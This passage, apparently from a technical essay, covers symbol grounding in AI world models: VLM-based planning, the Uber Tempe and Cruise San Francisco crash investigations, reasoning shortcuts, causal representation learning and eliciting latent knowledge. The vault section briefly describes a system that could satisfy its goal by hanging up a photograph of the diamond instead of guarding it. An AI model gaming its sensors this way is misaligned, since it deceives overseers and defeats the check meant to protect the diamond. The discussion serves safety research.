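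Their system keeps track of the VLM's uncertainty. For each predicate, it reads the probability the VLM assigns to "true" and to "false", and it treats the predicate as undecided if the VLM's most likely answer is that the image doesn't show whether it is true. It uses these probabilities to calculate the probability of each complete symbolic state, collects the most likely states until their total probability passes a threshold, and looks for one plan that works from all of them. With the radio in view, such a plan works whether the hand is empty or full.

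| Share of tasks completed | Simple | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM's answers taken as one definite state | 40.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% |
| Several likely states kept | 86.7% | 57.1% | 66.7% |

The same VLM, GPT-4.1, answered the questions in both rows, so most of the gain came from keeping its uncertainty. The percentages are consistent with as few as 15, 14 and 9 tasks, so the exact sizes of the gaps may not be reliable.

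Both remedies are for value errors. The robot can assign probabilities to holding the book and not holding it because its vocabulary can express both. A system that assigns probabilities over a fixed list of states gives none to a state that is not on the list, however carefully it calculates them.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with no reason to cross

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a second-by-second record of how the car's software had classified her. The software turned sensor data into named categories and predicted what each object would do by rules attached to its category, though it was not a symbolic world model of the kind that language models now write.

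The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", for unknown objects. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that it predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a likely goal based on its category. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. A pedestrian had no explicit goal either, except near a crosswalk. If an object's category changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

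The woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between that lane and stationary |
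| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The sensors worked, and the software tracked an object until the crash. The object's successive positions would have shown it moving steadily sideways towards the car's lane, but the software erased them each time it changed the object's category. The software also did not predict sideways travel for either a vehicle or a bicycle.

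The software put the woman in the wrong categories, and its designers had provided no goal that fitted what she was doing. Even the right category might not have been enough to predict her path. The NTSB wrote in its analysis that the system could identify pedestrians but "would not assign them an inherent goal of jaywalking". It could have predicted her path across the road only by continuously classifying her as a pedestrian and extrapolating from her speed. Elsewhere, both NTSB reports make the stronger claim that, because she was outside a crosswalk, the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

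Anyone who read the rules could have seen that jaywalking was missing, but they would have had to look for it. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed between junctions, and their training covered such people. The company's staff therefore had a concept that the software lacked.

The category errors were only part of the cause. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for one second, as designed, to avoid reacting to false alarms. It was also designed not to brake hard when doing so could only make a crash less severe. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its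 oversight of operators. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests. In simulations by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

Afterwards, Uber changed both of the rules behind the wrong predictions. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its category changed, and it could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also replayed the crash's sensor data through the newer software and reported that it recognised a pedestrian about 88 metres away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The newer version also had other changes, so the replay does not show how much the two corrected rules contributed.

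### San Francisco, 2023: a frontal collision recorded as a side impact

Five and a half years later, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, misclassified a collision and made a serious accident worse. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reconstructs what happened from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

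On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her with its left front wheel, and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, and dragged her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

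Under the rule described in Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's response to a collision depended on who else was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. In some cases the car stayed put, and in many others it pulled over out of traffic. The software labelled this collision as lateral and commanded the car to pull over, which might have been sensible if the label had been right. As in the example of the key and the spoon, someone who read only the rule would have found little wrong with it.

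The wrong label arose because the car had lost track of the woman. Koopman's timeline shows that the car stopped tracking her 2 seconds before hitting her and recognised her only intermittently after that, for the last time 0.3 seconds before the impact. The software diagnosed the collision from its object tracks just before the impact, when she was so close that the car's body hid much of her from the lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected the legs after the collision but neither classified nor tracked them.

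A value error also contributed. Koopman notes that a mistake in the car's map position helped trigger the pull-over, and the car had actually been driving in the lane next to the kerb. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported Exponent's finding that the car failed to locate the woman after the impact and mistook a frontal collision for one from the side.

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the car accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle. That fits the seconds before the Nissan hit her much better than the seconds afterwards. Some 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car's impact, its predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not consider that possibility. The values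 were good enough, but the car lacked a relation between two other road users, "may collide with", on which it could have acted.

As with the hidden ghosts in *Ms. Pac-Man*, the sensors did not recognise everything that was there. Koopman argues that the car had enough recent information to suspect that it had hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her, and that it should not have moved again without a remote operator's approval. It stopped only after its wheel slipped against the trapped woman and the software detected a fault in the car's movement. The investigators found that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

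Errors of this kind are rare, so they hardly affect an average such as F1. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this fault once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled the software on 950 vehicles and wrote that the car would have remained stationary with the update. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the crash, and Uber's system had reported no sensor or system failures in Tempe. In both cases the components largely worked as their designers specified, but their categories did not fit the situation.

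The two cars also differed in how they handled objects they could not classify. Uber's software treated an unknown object as stationary and ignored it unless it was in the car's path. Cruise's software treated unexplained "occupied space" ahead of the car as a possible person. This rule made the car brake a quarter of a second before the impact, when the software no longer recognised a pedestrian. Koopman counts this braking among the things that went right. But no comparable rule kept the car still after it had stopped with the unrecognised pedestrian underneath it.

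## Does accurate prediction force symbols to mean what their names say?

In Tempe and San Francisco, wrong symbols led to wrong predictions, and investigators could work backwards from the predictions to the symbols. Developers could avoid labelling images by training *E* on outcomes alone and correcting it until everything *f* predicts from its symbols comes true, but this gets the symbols right only if every wrong symbol eventually causes a wrong prediction. Wrong symbols often cause none, as in a reasoning shortcut, which is a wrong assignment of inputs to symbols that still yields correct final predictions.

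### Equal answers from different symbols

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory of reasoning shortcuts, which concerns a simpler pipeline than a world model. A neural network, the concept extractor, turns an input into symbols, and a fixed logical rule, the inference layer, computes an answer from them. The network corresponds to *E* and the rule to *f*, so f(s) here is the answer that the rule gives for state *s*. During training, the network receives inputs and correct answers but no labels for the symbols, because such labels are expensive to collect.

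Let `E*` be the perception module that reads every input as its designers intended. Training looks for the network that gives the recorded answers the highest probability, which statisticians call the maximum likelihood. If the rule is correct and the data are unlimited, a network that commits to one state per input reaches the maximum exactly when its answers match the intended ones:

```
f(E(o)) = f(E*(o))    for every input o that occurs in training
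```

This condition compares only answers. If *f* gives a different answer for every state, equal answers imply equal states, and accurate prediction does force the symbols to be right. But suppose *f* gives the same answer for two different states *p* and *q*, and *p* occurs in training. A network that returns *q* wherever `E*` returns *p*, and otherwise agrees with `E*`, still gets every answer right because f(q) = f(p), so it also reaches the maximum. Yet it returns the wrong state for every input whose true state is *p*. Training on answers therefore cannot always identify the intended perception module. More examples of the same kind do not help, because both networks answer all of them correctly.

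Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed how to count the shortcuts in a task. Let *g* be a relabelling, a map from each true state to the state that the network reports for it. The relabelling fits the data if f(g(s)) = f(s) for every state *s* that occurs in training. One relabelling that always fits is the one that changes nothing, so:

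```
number of shortcuts = (number of relabellings g that fit) − 1
```

If *M* states share an answer and all of them occur in training, a flexible enough network can map each one to any of the *M*, which multiplies the number of fitting relabellings by M^M. The formula covers only networks that assign a single state to each input. Under the usual probabilistic versions of the rule, every other shortcut is a mixture of the ones the formula counts. If the count is zero, a network that reaches the maximum must assign every training input its intended state.

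Yang and others (2024) proved a more pessimistic result, which the survey restates. The knowledge complexity, KC, is the number of states that the rule excludes for an answer, averaged over the answers in the data. With *N* possible states, KC is at most N − 1, which it reaches when every answer leaves exactly one state.

```
if KC < N − 1, some network E has  R_answer(E) = 0  and  R_symbol(E) → ∞
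```

`R_answer` and `R_symbol` are the expected losses on answers and on symbols, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer or symbol. The theorem implies that a network can predict every answer perfectly and still be arbitrarily wrong about the symbols. It assumes that the network can learn any assignment of symbols to inputs, and it shows that such networks exist but not that training will find them.

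### Sixty readings of four digits

In a standard test task, a network learns to predict the sum of two handwritten digits. Suppose the training set has only two examples, a picture of a 4 and a 5 labeled 9 and a picture of a 3 and a 2 labeled 5. The network reads each digit separately, so it must assign one value to each of the four shapes.

The 4 and the 5 must add up to 9, so the 4 can be read as any value from 0 to 9 and the 5 as the remainder, which gives 10 choices. The 3 and the 2 must add up to 5, so neither value can exceed 5, which gives 6 choices. The pairs have no digit in common, so 10 × 6 = 60 assignments fit, and only one of them is intended. For example, a network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. Further information reduces the number of assignments that fit.

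| What the training data contain | Assignments that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
| The sums, and a requirement that no two shapes share a value | 36 |
| The sums, and whether the first digit is larger than the second | 15 |
| The sums and the products | 4 |
| The sums, the products and the comparison | 1 |
| The two sums, plus 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |
| The two sums, plus a label for one digit in each pair | 1 |

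On these two examples, the network can still read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, because swapping the two digits changes neither their sum nor their product. Marconato and colleagues write that the products alone remove every shortcut, but that doesn't hold here.

Addition has no shortcuts if the training set covers all pairs of digits and one network reads each digit separately. Wang and others (2023) found the condition behind this for inputs made of *k* parts of the same type. The rule must give a different answer for *k* copies of one symbol than for *k* copies of any other, as 0 + 0 differs from 1 + 1. The error rate on symbols is then at most of the order of the *k*-th root of the error rate on answers. For pairs, if 1 per cent of sums are wrong, this guarantees only that the network misreads at most about 10 per cent of the digits, times a constant.

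Ruling out the shortcuts does not ensure that a network learns the right digits either. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, trained several systems on four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Three assignments fit these sums, and the two unintended ones get only 0 and 1 right. The best systems scored 41 per cent on test digits, the score such a shortcut would give. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the intended assignment. With that sum, NeurASP, an existing system, rose to 97 per cent, but Takemura and Inoue's own method reached only 68 per cent and needed two further sums to reach 99.5. A third system, DeepProbLog, stayed at 0.2 per cent throughout. Any assignment that fits the sums would score about 40 per cent or more, so a shortcut alone cannot explain DeepProbLog's score.

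A system can also satisfy a rule by ensuring that the rule never applies. For example, a car's software could satisfy every pedestrian rule by never detecting a pedestrian. In another experiment, Takemura and Inoue replaced the labels on all the sixes with the rule that an image is a 6 if it reads as a 9 when turned upside down. One system satisfied the rule every time by never reading an upside-down six as a 9, and it recognised none of the sixes.

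### Pedestrians as red lights

The best-known example uses dashcam pictures and three yes-or-no symbols for green light, red light and pedestrian. The car may go only if the light is green, no light is red and nobody is in the road, so one of the eight possible states means "go" and the other seven mean "stop".

A network that reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian gives the correct answer on every picture, even if the training set contains all eight states, because the rule treats the two symbols the same way. A network free to learn any reading has 7^7 − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts here. If the correct answer is "go" for half the pictures, the knowledge complexity is (7 + 1) / 2 = 4, well below the 7 that would rule shortcuts out.

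This does no harm as long as the car only has to stop and go. Marconato and colleagues point out that a shortcut doesn't affect the accuracy of the answers. But if the car stops for a pedestrian and someone asks why, the explanation from the readable part of the system will be a red light that isn't there. And if an engineer proves that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true, the proof is correct but doesn't cover any pedestrians the network mistakes for red lights.

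The harm comes when somebody reuses the symbols. In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues imagine moving the trained network into an autonomous ambulance, with an added rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency. The network classifies people in the road as a red light, so the ambulance drives on. Training the network on emergencies with the same rule would have corrected the confusion. An ambulance on call should pass a red light but stop for a pedestrian, so a network that confused the two would have given wrong answers.

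Nobody knows how common such confusions are in deployed systems. The survey cites many cases in which networks trained in the ordinary way on benchmark tasks, including driving tasks, learned shortcuts.

### The same argument for transition programs

A transition program demands more of its symbols than a single answer does, because successive states have to fit together. Let h(s) stand for everything about state *s* that the training data record directly, such as whether a lamp is lit. Consider a relabelling *g* that meets two conditions:

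```
f(g(s), a) = g(f(s, a))    for every state s and action a
h(g(s))    = h(s)          for every state s
```

Under the first condition, *g* commutes with *f*, so relabelling a state and then acting gives the same result as acting and then relabelling. Under the second, relabelling leaves everything recorded in the data unchanged. Now replace *E* with a module that applies *E* and then *g*. If the original pipeline goes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the new one goes through g(s₀), g(s₁), g(s₂), …, because *g* commutes with *f* at each step. Its predictions about the lamp are h(g(s₁)), h(g(s₂)), …, which equal the original ones by the second condition. A developer who compares each predicted state with the state perceived in the next image also finds no discrepancy, because both carry the same relabelling. The new module therefore predicts exactly as well as *E* for any sequence of actions.

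A complete example has two switches and a lamp. Each switch is up or down, each action toggles one switch, and the lamp is lit when exactly one switch is up.

```python
def f(s, a):
    s = dict(s)
    if a == "toggle_1": s["up_1"] = not s["up_1"]
    if a == "toggle_2": s["up_2"] = not s["up_2"]
    return s

def h(s):
    return {"lamp": s["up_1"] != s["up_2"]}
```

Let *g* swap "up" and "down" on both switches. Toggling a switch reverses it whichever position is called "up", so *g* commutes with *f*. If exactly one switch is up, exactly one is still up after the swap, so the lamp doesn't change. So a perception module that reports every raised switch as lowered and every lowered switch as raised passes every test, however much data the developers collect.

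Now add a fuse that blows when both switches are up, and add its condition to *h*.

| Switches in the room | What the swapped module reports | Lamp | Fuse in the room | Fuse predicted from the swapped report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both down | Both up | Off | Intact | Blown |
| Only switch 1 up | Only switch 2 up | Lit | Intact | Intact |
| Only switch 2 up | Only switch 1 up | Lit | Intact | Intact |
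| Both up | Both down | Off | Blown | Intact |

One observation of both switches down with the fuse intact rules out the swapped module, because the fuse responds differently to up and down. Nothing in the room did so before the fuse was added.

Counting relabellings shows how much the actions contribute. There are 4^4 = 256 ways to map four states to four states.

| What the data contain | Relabellings that fit |
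|---|---|
| Still images and the lamp | 16 |
| Images before and after each toggle, and the lamp | 2 |
| Still images, the lamp and the fuse | 4 |
| Images before and after each toggle, the lamp and the fuse | 1 |

The 16 in the first row is the count Marconato and colleagues give for XOR, the logical operation the lamp computes. Toggles bring it down to 2 because, once the network has a reading for "both down", each toggle determines the reading of the state it leads to. That leaves four candidates, two of which the lamp excludes. The reduction depends on comparing each predicted state with the state *E* outputs next. A system that checked only its lamp predictions would keep all 16 even with toggles, because the lamp depends only on whether the number of raised switches is odd.

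Comparing predicted states with the states *E* reports, and recording nothing else, is not enough either. In the toy room with the key and the locked door, suppose *E* ignores the camera and always reports that the agent has the key, that no key is on the floor and that the door is open. No action changes this report, so *f* predicts the next one correctly every time. Only an outcome that does not pass through *E*, such as a collision with the shut door, can expose the failure.

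Real programs contain many asymmetries like the fuse, and each one removes shortcuts. A swap of `has_key` and `door_open` would not last long in the toy room. But tasks often retain some symmetry. The survey describes a game by Umili and others (2024) in which an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. Exchanging the symbols for pickaxe and gem changes no reward, so the agent learns to play just as well with the names swapped. The swap can cause errors if somebody reuses the symbols in a new task, such as one that requires only the gem.

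The example of the key and the metal spoon from the first section does not depend on any symmetry in *f*. The condition for a perfect score covers only inputs that occur in training, so if no training image contains a spoon, the data do not constrain what *E* outputs for an image of one.

These results also assume that *f* is fixed and correct. If the system learns *f* too, every one-to-one relabelling *g* remains possible, because the system can rewrite the program to undo the relabelling, apply the old rule and relabel the result. The survey calls cases in which a system learns wrong symbols, wrong rules or both and still answers correctly joint reasoning shortcuts. They can vastly outnumber ordinary shortcuts. Labels for the symbols help less here, since a network can learn every symbol correctly and still learn the wrong rule. PoE-World and WorldCoder avoid much of this trouble because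 their symbols have meanings before the language model writes *f*.

### How much actions can identify

Causal representation learning studies the general question of when a learner can recover hidden variables, which may influence one another, from only the observations they produce. Interventions are the main source of information. A perfect intervention sets a variable independently of its usual causes, as when a hand moves a switch.

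The theorems on how much data this takes are encouraging. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews a result by Squires and others (2023) for variables that influence one another linearly and mix linearly in the observations. One perfect intervention per variable is enough to recover the model, and in the worst case it is necessary. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, if each intervention changes several variables at once, the number of different conditions needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of variables, even if the learner isn't told which variables changed. No method could do better than logarithmic growth, even if it observed all the variables directly.

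However, "recover" has a weaker meaning in these theorems than a reader of *f* would want. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula:

```
Z_j = ψ_j(Z*_π(j))    for each variable j
```

Here *Z* denotes the learned variables and `Z*` the true ones. The permutation *π* can shuffle the variables, and each *ψ* can be any invertible function of a single variable. A learner thus succeeds if each learned variable corresponds to one true variable, whatever its position or scale. A variable with two values has only two invertible functions, one that keeps the values and one that swaps them. A learner that reports every raised switch as lowered and every lowered switch as raised therefore counts as having recovered the variable perfectly. According to *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026), recovery up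 to order and scale is the best possible result in the linear setting without further assumptions about the variables.

An agent that knows its own actions can do somewhat better. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that knowing which interventions act on the same variable is equivalent to knowing their targets up to a reordering. If the actions also have names that people understand, such as `toggle_1` and `toggle_2`, the names show which variable is which, so no relabelling that exchanges the two switches fits the data with toggles. The names do not show which position is "up", but a person could determine that for each variable with a few labelled images.

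A robot in a kitchen is unlikely to get such clean data. When it picks up a cup, it changes the cup's position, the state of its own hand and the free space on the table at once. Many of the theorems also assume linear relations, which do not hold for camera images.

### The price of finding and removing shortcuts

Before training, developers can ask whether a set of rules admits shortcuts. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, analyzed how hard this question is when each network output must stand for one symbol. Deciding that no shortcut exists is coNP-complete. Developers can check a proposed shortcut quickly, but no fast method can certify the absence of shortcuts for every problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting all the solutions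 of a logical formula. Finding the smallest set of labels from a given list of candidates that removes the shortcuts is NP-hard.

Symbols can also be ambiguous when no two of them can trade places. Takemura and colleagues give the example of three outputs whose values must each be one more than the last, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but replacing 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and 2 with 0 breaks none. Three readings therefore fit the rules, and a label for one value is enough to choose between them.

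Finding shortcuts is hard in the worst case but can be fast on ordinary problems. Takemura and colleagues searched for shortcuts in eight benchmark tasks, stopping at 10,000, and each search took about half a second or less. When every output had to stand for a different symbol, two tasks had no shortcuts and four had thousands.

They also showed that, with *k* shortcuts and *r* possible symbols, singling out the intended reading takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up, and at most as many as there are outputs on which the fitting readings disagree. Suppose four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the only rules are that each of two pairs adds up to 3. Eight one-to-one readings fit, and two well-chosen labels are enough. On the driving benchmark BDD-OIA, the repair procedure had to fix all 21 outputs, which amounts to labelling everything. Takemura and colleagues used only a few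 artificial examples for this task, so the full training data might leave less to repair. On a second driving task, neither of their two repair strategies succeeded within 100 rounds. They blame the task's weak rules, although fixing all 21 outputs should always leave a single reading.

The last two columns of the table below follow the survey by Marconato and colleagues, which summarizes whether each remedy has removed all shortcuts.

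| Remedy | What it costs | Digit arithmetic | Driving pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for the symbols | Many labelled images | Yes | No |
| Prototypes: each symbol has to resemble a few labelled examples | A few labelled images per symbol | Yes | No |
| Training on several tasks that share symbols | Correct answers for each extra task | Yes | Not tested |
| Reconstruction: a second network has to redraw the input from the symbols | No labels, but more computation | Yes | Not tested |
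| Entropy: a penalty for using only a few of the possible symbols | Almost nothing | Not tested | No |

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols, but in the worst case people have to label every combination, because a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations and get the rest wrong. Twenty-one yes-or-no symbols have about two million combinations. A network that processes each object separately needs far fewer labels, because what it learns about a digit in one pair applies to every other pair. Even without labels, separate processing reduces the number of shortcuts, from 15 to 1 in the case of two binary digits and their XOR. However, it requires a way to divide the image into objects first.

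Among the remedies that use labels, prototypes need the fewest. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes versions that need only one labelled example per symbol and provably reduce shortcuts if the symbols are reasonably easy to tell apart. These versions also require researchers to derive a new training objective by hand for each task. Reconstruction needs no labels, but it mainly rules out readings that merge two things into one symbol. In the digit example it would reduce 60 assignments to 36, but in the room with the switches it would not rule out a module that swaps "up" and "down".

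A network that distinguishes the right categories but gives them the wrong names is easy to repair by renaming its symbols, since a few labelled images show which name belongs to which symbol. If the network uses one symbol for both pedestrians and red lights, renaming cannot separate them.

When shortcuts remain, a system can still signal which of its symbols are in doubt. Most networks don't, and they tend to be confident even about symbols they have learned wrongly, partly because many of them give each symbol a separate probability. Suppose the lamp is off and there is no fuse. A well-calibrated network would give probability one half to "both up" and one half to "both down". A network that rates the switches separately can express this uncertainty only by rating each switch as equally likely to be up or down, which puts a quarter on each of the four states, including the two in which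 the lamp would be lit.

A method called bears addresses this by training several networks, usually 5 to 10, and rewarding them for finding different readings that all give correct answers. The networks agree on a symbol where the rules and data fix its meaning. Where they don't, one network may report a pedestrian and another a red light. People can then label the disputed symbols first, which the survey reports works better than labelling the symbols a single network is unsure about. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut. Testing the symbols directly against labelled images would catch that.

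## Do human labels or a vision-language model's words fix the meaning?

Labelled images tie a symbol to the world without relying on the outcomes that *f* predicts. A person notes whether a picture shows a key in the hand, and *E* learns to give the same answer. This would settle the case of the swapped switches, since one labelled picture shows which position is "up". But a label records a person's judgement, which may be wrong.

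### What a label records

Christiano, who worked on the vault example and on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), wrote this difference down as two formulas. In slightly changed notation, they are:

```
labeller's answer = Answer(q, P_H(w | view_H(w) = o))
intended answer   = Answer(q, c(P_M(v | view_M(v) = o)))
```

The first line describes a person who sees the observation *o* and answers the question *q*, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" Each *w* is a way the world might be, in the person's own categories. `P_H(w)` is how likely the person finds *w* before looking, and `view_H(w)` is what the person expects the camera to show if *w* is true. The upright bar means "given that". The person rules out every *w* that would not have produced *o* and weighs the rest by how likely they seemed beforehand, and `Answer` turns the resulting beliefs into a yes or a no. In the second line, a machine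 reasons the same way with its own categories *v* and expectations `P_M` and `view_M`. The function *c* converts its conclusions into the person's categories, for instance by turning a cluster of points into "the diamond".

Suppose the labeller believes that one time in a thousand somebody hangs a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, and that the resulting frame looks just like a real one. After seeing the frame, the labeller is still 99.9 per cent sure that the diamond is there and answers yes. The machine starts from the same odds, but it has learned that a faint dot pattern in the frame is 10,000 times as likely if the camera is filming a print as if it is filming the diamond. Its odds become 999 to 10,000, or about a 9 per cent chance that the diamond is there, so the intended answer is no. Both updates are correct given the model behind them, but the labeller's model treats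 the dots as noise.

The first line is the human simulator from the vault example, and the second is the direct translator. Training *E* on labels teaches it to compute the first, and, as with the two reporters, correct labels cannot make it compute the second instead. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about chatbots that learn from graded answers.

Christiano looked for a property that would separate the two. A flawless fake differs only slightly from a fake with a visible crooked edge, yet the labeller says "diamond" to one and "fake" to the other. The intended translation has no such jump. He therefore considered requiring that small changes, such as turning the camera a little to the left, have matching effects in both models:

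```
c(change_M(t, v)) = change_H(t, c(v))    for every change t and every v
```

This has the same form as the condition for relabellings that commute with *f*. But to apply it, we would first have to know what "turning the camera a little" corresponds to inside the machine's model, and Christiano saw no way to learn that without using the labeller's flawed translation.

### A proof about the diamond

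Suppose a readable program now models the vault, and *E* has learned its symbols from labelled frames.

```python
def f(s, a):
    s = dict(s)
    if a == "open_vault": s["vault_open"] = True
    if a == "shut_vault": s["vault_open"] = False
    if a == "take_out" and s["vault_open"]: s["diamond_in_vault"] = False
    return s
```

If the vault starts shut with the diamond inside, and the system never performs `open_vault`, then `diamond_in_vault` stays true for any number of steps. Anyone can check this in a minute, because only the last rule can make `diamond_in_vault` false, that rule needs `vault_open` to be true, and only `open_vault` makes `vault_open` true.

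A thief cuts through the floor, takes the diamond and hangs a photograph of it in front of the camera. *E* receives the next frame and returns `diamond_in_vault` as true, as a labeller would. The program predicted the same value, so comparing the predicted and perceived states reveals no mismatch. The proof still holds, but only for the symbol. Because *E* learned the symbol from labels, a true value means only that a person who saw the footage would say the diamond is there.

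An auditor might notice that the program has no rule for cutting through the floor and add one that lets the diamond disappear at any step. The proof then fails, as it should, and the system has to rely on *E* to tell whether the diamond is gone. *E* still reports that it is there. If the system also chooses its own actions and its goal is to keep *E* reporting `diamond_in_vault` as true, hanging up a photograph serves that goal as well as guarding the diamond does.

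### When the network could know more than the labeller

How serious this is depends on why the label is wrong or missing. Often the fact is plainly visible, as when a thief carries the diamond out in front of the camera, or when the robot's gripper is empty and a radio stands behind it. People label such pictures correctly, and if *E* gets them wrong, a person can find the mistake by comparing the symbol with the picture. More labels and a better network help in these cases.

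Sometimes the view misleads the labeller, but a better check would reveal the truth. A guard could walk into the vault, or a scale under the pedestal could show that the weight has changed. Developers can then replace the labeller's answer with the result of that check. Friedl and colleagues show that correct feedback can, under certain circumstances, give an agent an incentive to answer honestly. If the frame contains no trace of the deception, however, *E* cannot learn to detect it from the frame, whoever writes the labels. In that case *E* has no hidden knowledge to elicit, and developers need another sensor.

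The ELK problem proper arises only when the network's features contain information that no person could get with any available check. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a copy that passes all the guard's tests but scatters light in a way that leaves a regular trace in the footage. The network may have a feature that responds to this trace, but nobody can write labels that would make *E* use it, because nobody knows which frames show the copy.

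This is more likely when *E* is a large pretrained model. A small network that learns one symbol from scratch mainly develops features that help it reproduce the labels. A model pretrained on a huge collection of images already has features for many other purposes, perhaps including some that distinguish a stone from a print of a stone. Training on labels then mostly selects which of these features the output depends on. So the models that need the fewest labels are also the most likely to contain information that the labels leave out.

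### A vision-language model as labeller

A VLM can take over the labelling. *RM-VLM* (2026) does this in a robot simulation with a drawer, a window and two locks. A VLM answers questions about recorded frames, and the researchers then train a small network on its answers. One of the symbols means "the drawer is unlocked", and the VLM decides whether it is true by checking whether the drawer's handle is red. In the simulator, a red handle always means a locked drawer. If somebody painted an unlocked drawer's handle red in a real kitchen, the symbol would wrongly indicate that the drawer was locked.

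In *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) use a VLM both to invent the vocabulary and to apply it. Their system, pix2pred, learns from a handful of demonstrations. Each is a sequence of pictures, with the name of the skill used between one picture and the next, such as picking up or wiping. The system also receives descriptions of the objects and a few starting predicates for stating goals. It then works in four steps.

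1. The VLM looks at each demonstration and proposes facts such as OnTop(apple, table), together with synonyms and antonyms. The system replaces the particular objects with variables, which usually gives more than 100 candidate predicates.
2. The VLM labels every candidate as true, false or unknown in every picture. The system counts unknown as false.
3. A search adds one predicate at a time, learns rules from the labels and keeps the predicate that most improves a score for efficient planning. It stops when the improvement becomes too small. To tolerate labelling errors in the simulated tasks, a rule's precondition needs to hold in only 80 per cent of the examples.
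4. In a new scene, the VLM labels the chosen predicates, and a standard planner finds a sequence of skills that reaches the goal.

From demonstrations of single burgers, for example, the system learned that cooking requires a patty on the grill and an empty hand, and makes cooked(patty) true. Athalye and colleagues also tested it on a four-legged Spot robot, after 6 human demonstrations of clearing and wiping tables and 10 of operating a juicer. They varied the objects, the room and the goal. The system produced a correct plan in all 15 cleaning tests and 10 of 15 juicing tests. A VLM that planned directly, with the same demonstrations in its prompt, produced correct plans in 11 and 5. In all five failed juicing tests, the learned rules were right and the VLM had misread a predicate.

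The juicer has one outlet for juice and another for waste, and the VLM could not reliably tell whether a cup stood under the right one. The researchers tried several names, including UnderWasteValve and ReadyToReceiveWaste, but none worked, so they marked and labelled the two regions on the table. The system finally learned the predicate InsideWasteValveRegion, and what it refers to depends largely on those marks.

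In the third step, the search prefers whichever of several near-synonyms the VLM labels most reliably, which filters out many bad labels. But reliable labels can still be consistently wrong, and the prompt could cause such errors. For every picture after the first, the VLM receives its previous answers and the name of the skill that just ran, and it must describe the changes it expects before those it sees. This makes its answers more accurate when skills work. If a skill failed without any obvious sign, the same information could lead the VLM to report the result it expected.

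Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *VisualPredicator*, write each predicate as a short program that can put a question to a VLM. One of them decides whether a robot is holding a block. In simplified form, it works like this:

```python
def holding(robot, block, image):
    if fingers_open(robot): return False
    close_up = crop(image, around=(robot, block))
    return ask_vlm("Is the robot holding this block?", close_up)
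```

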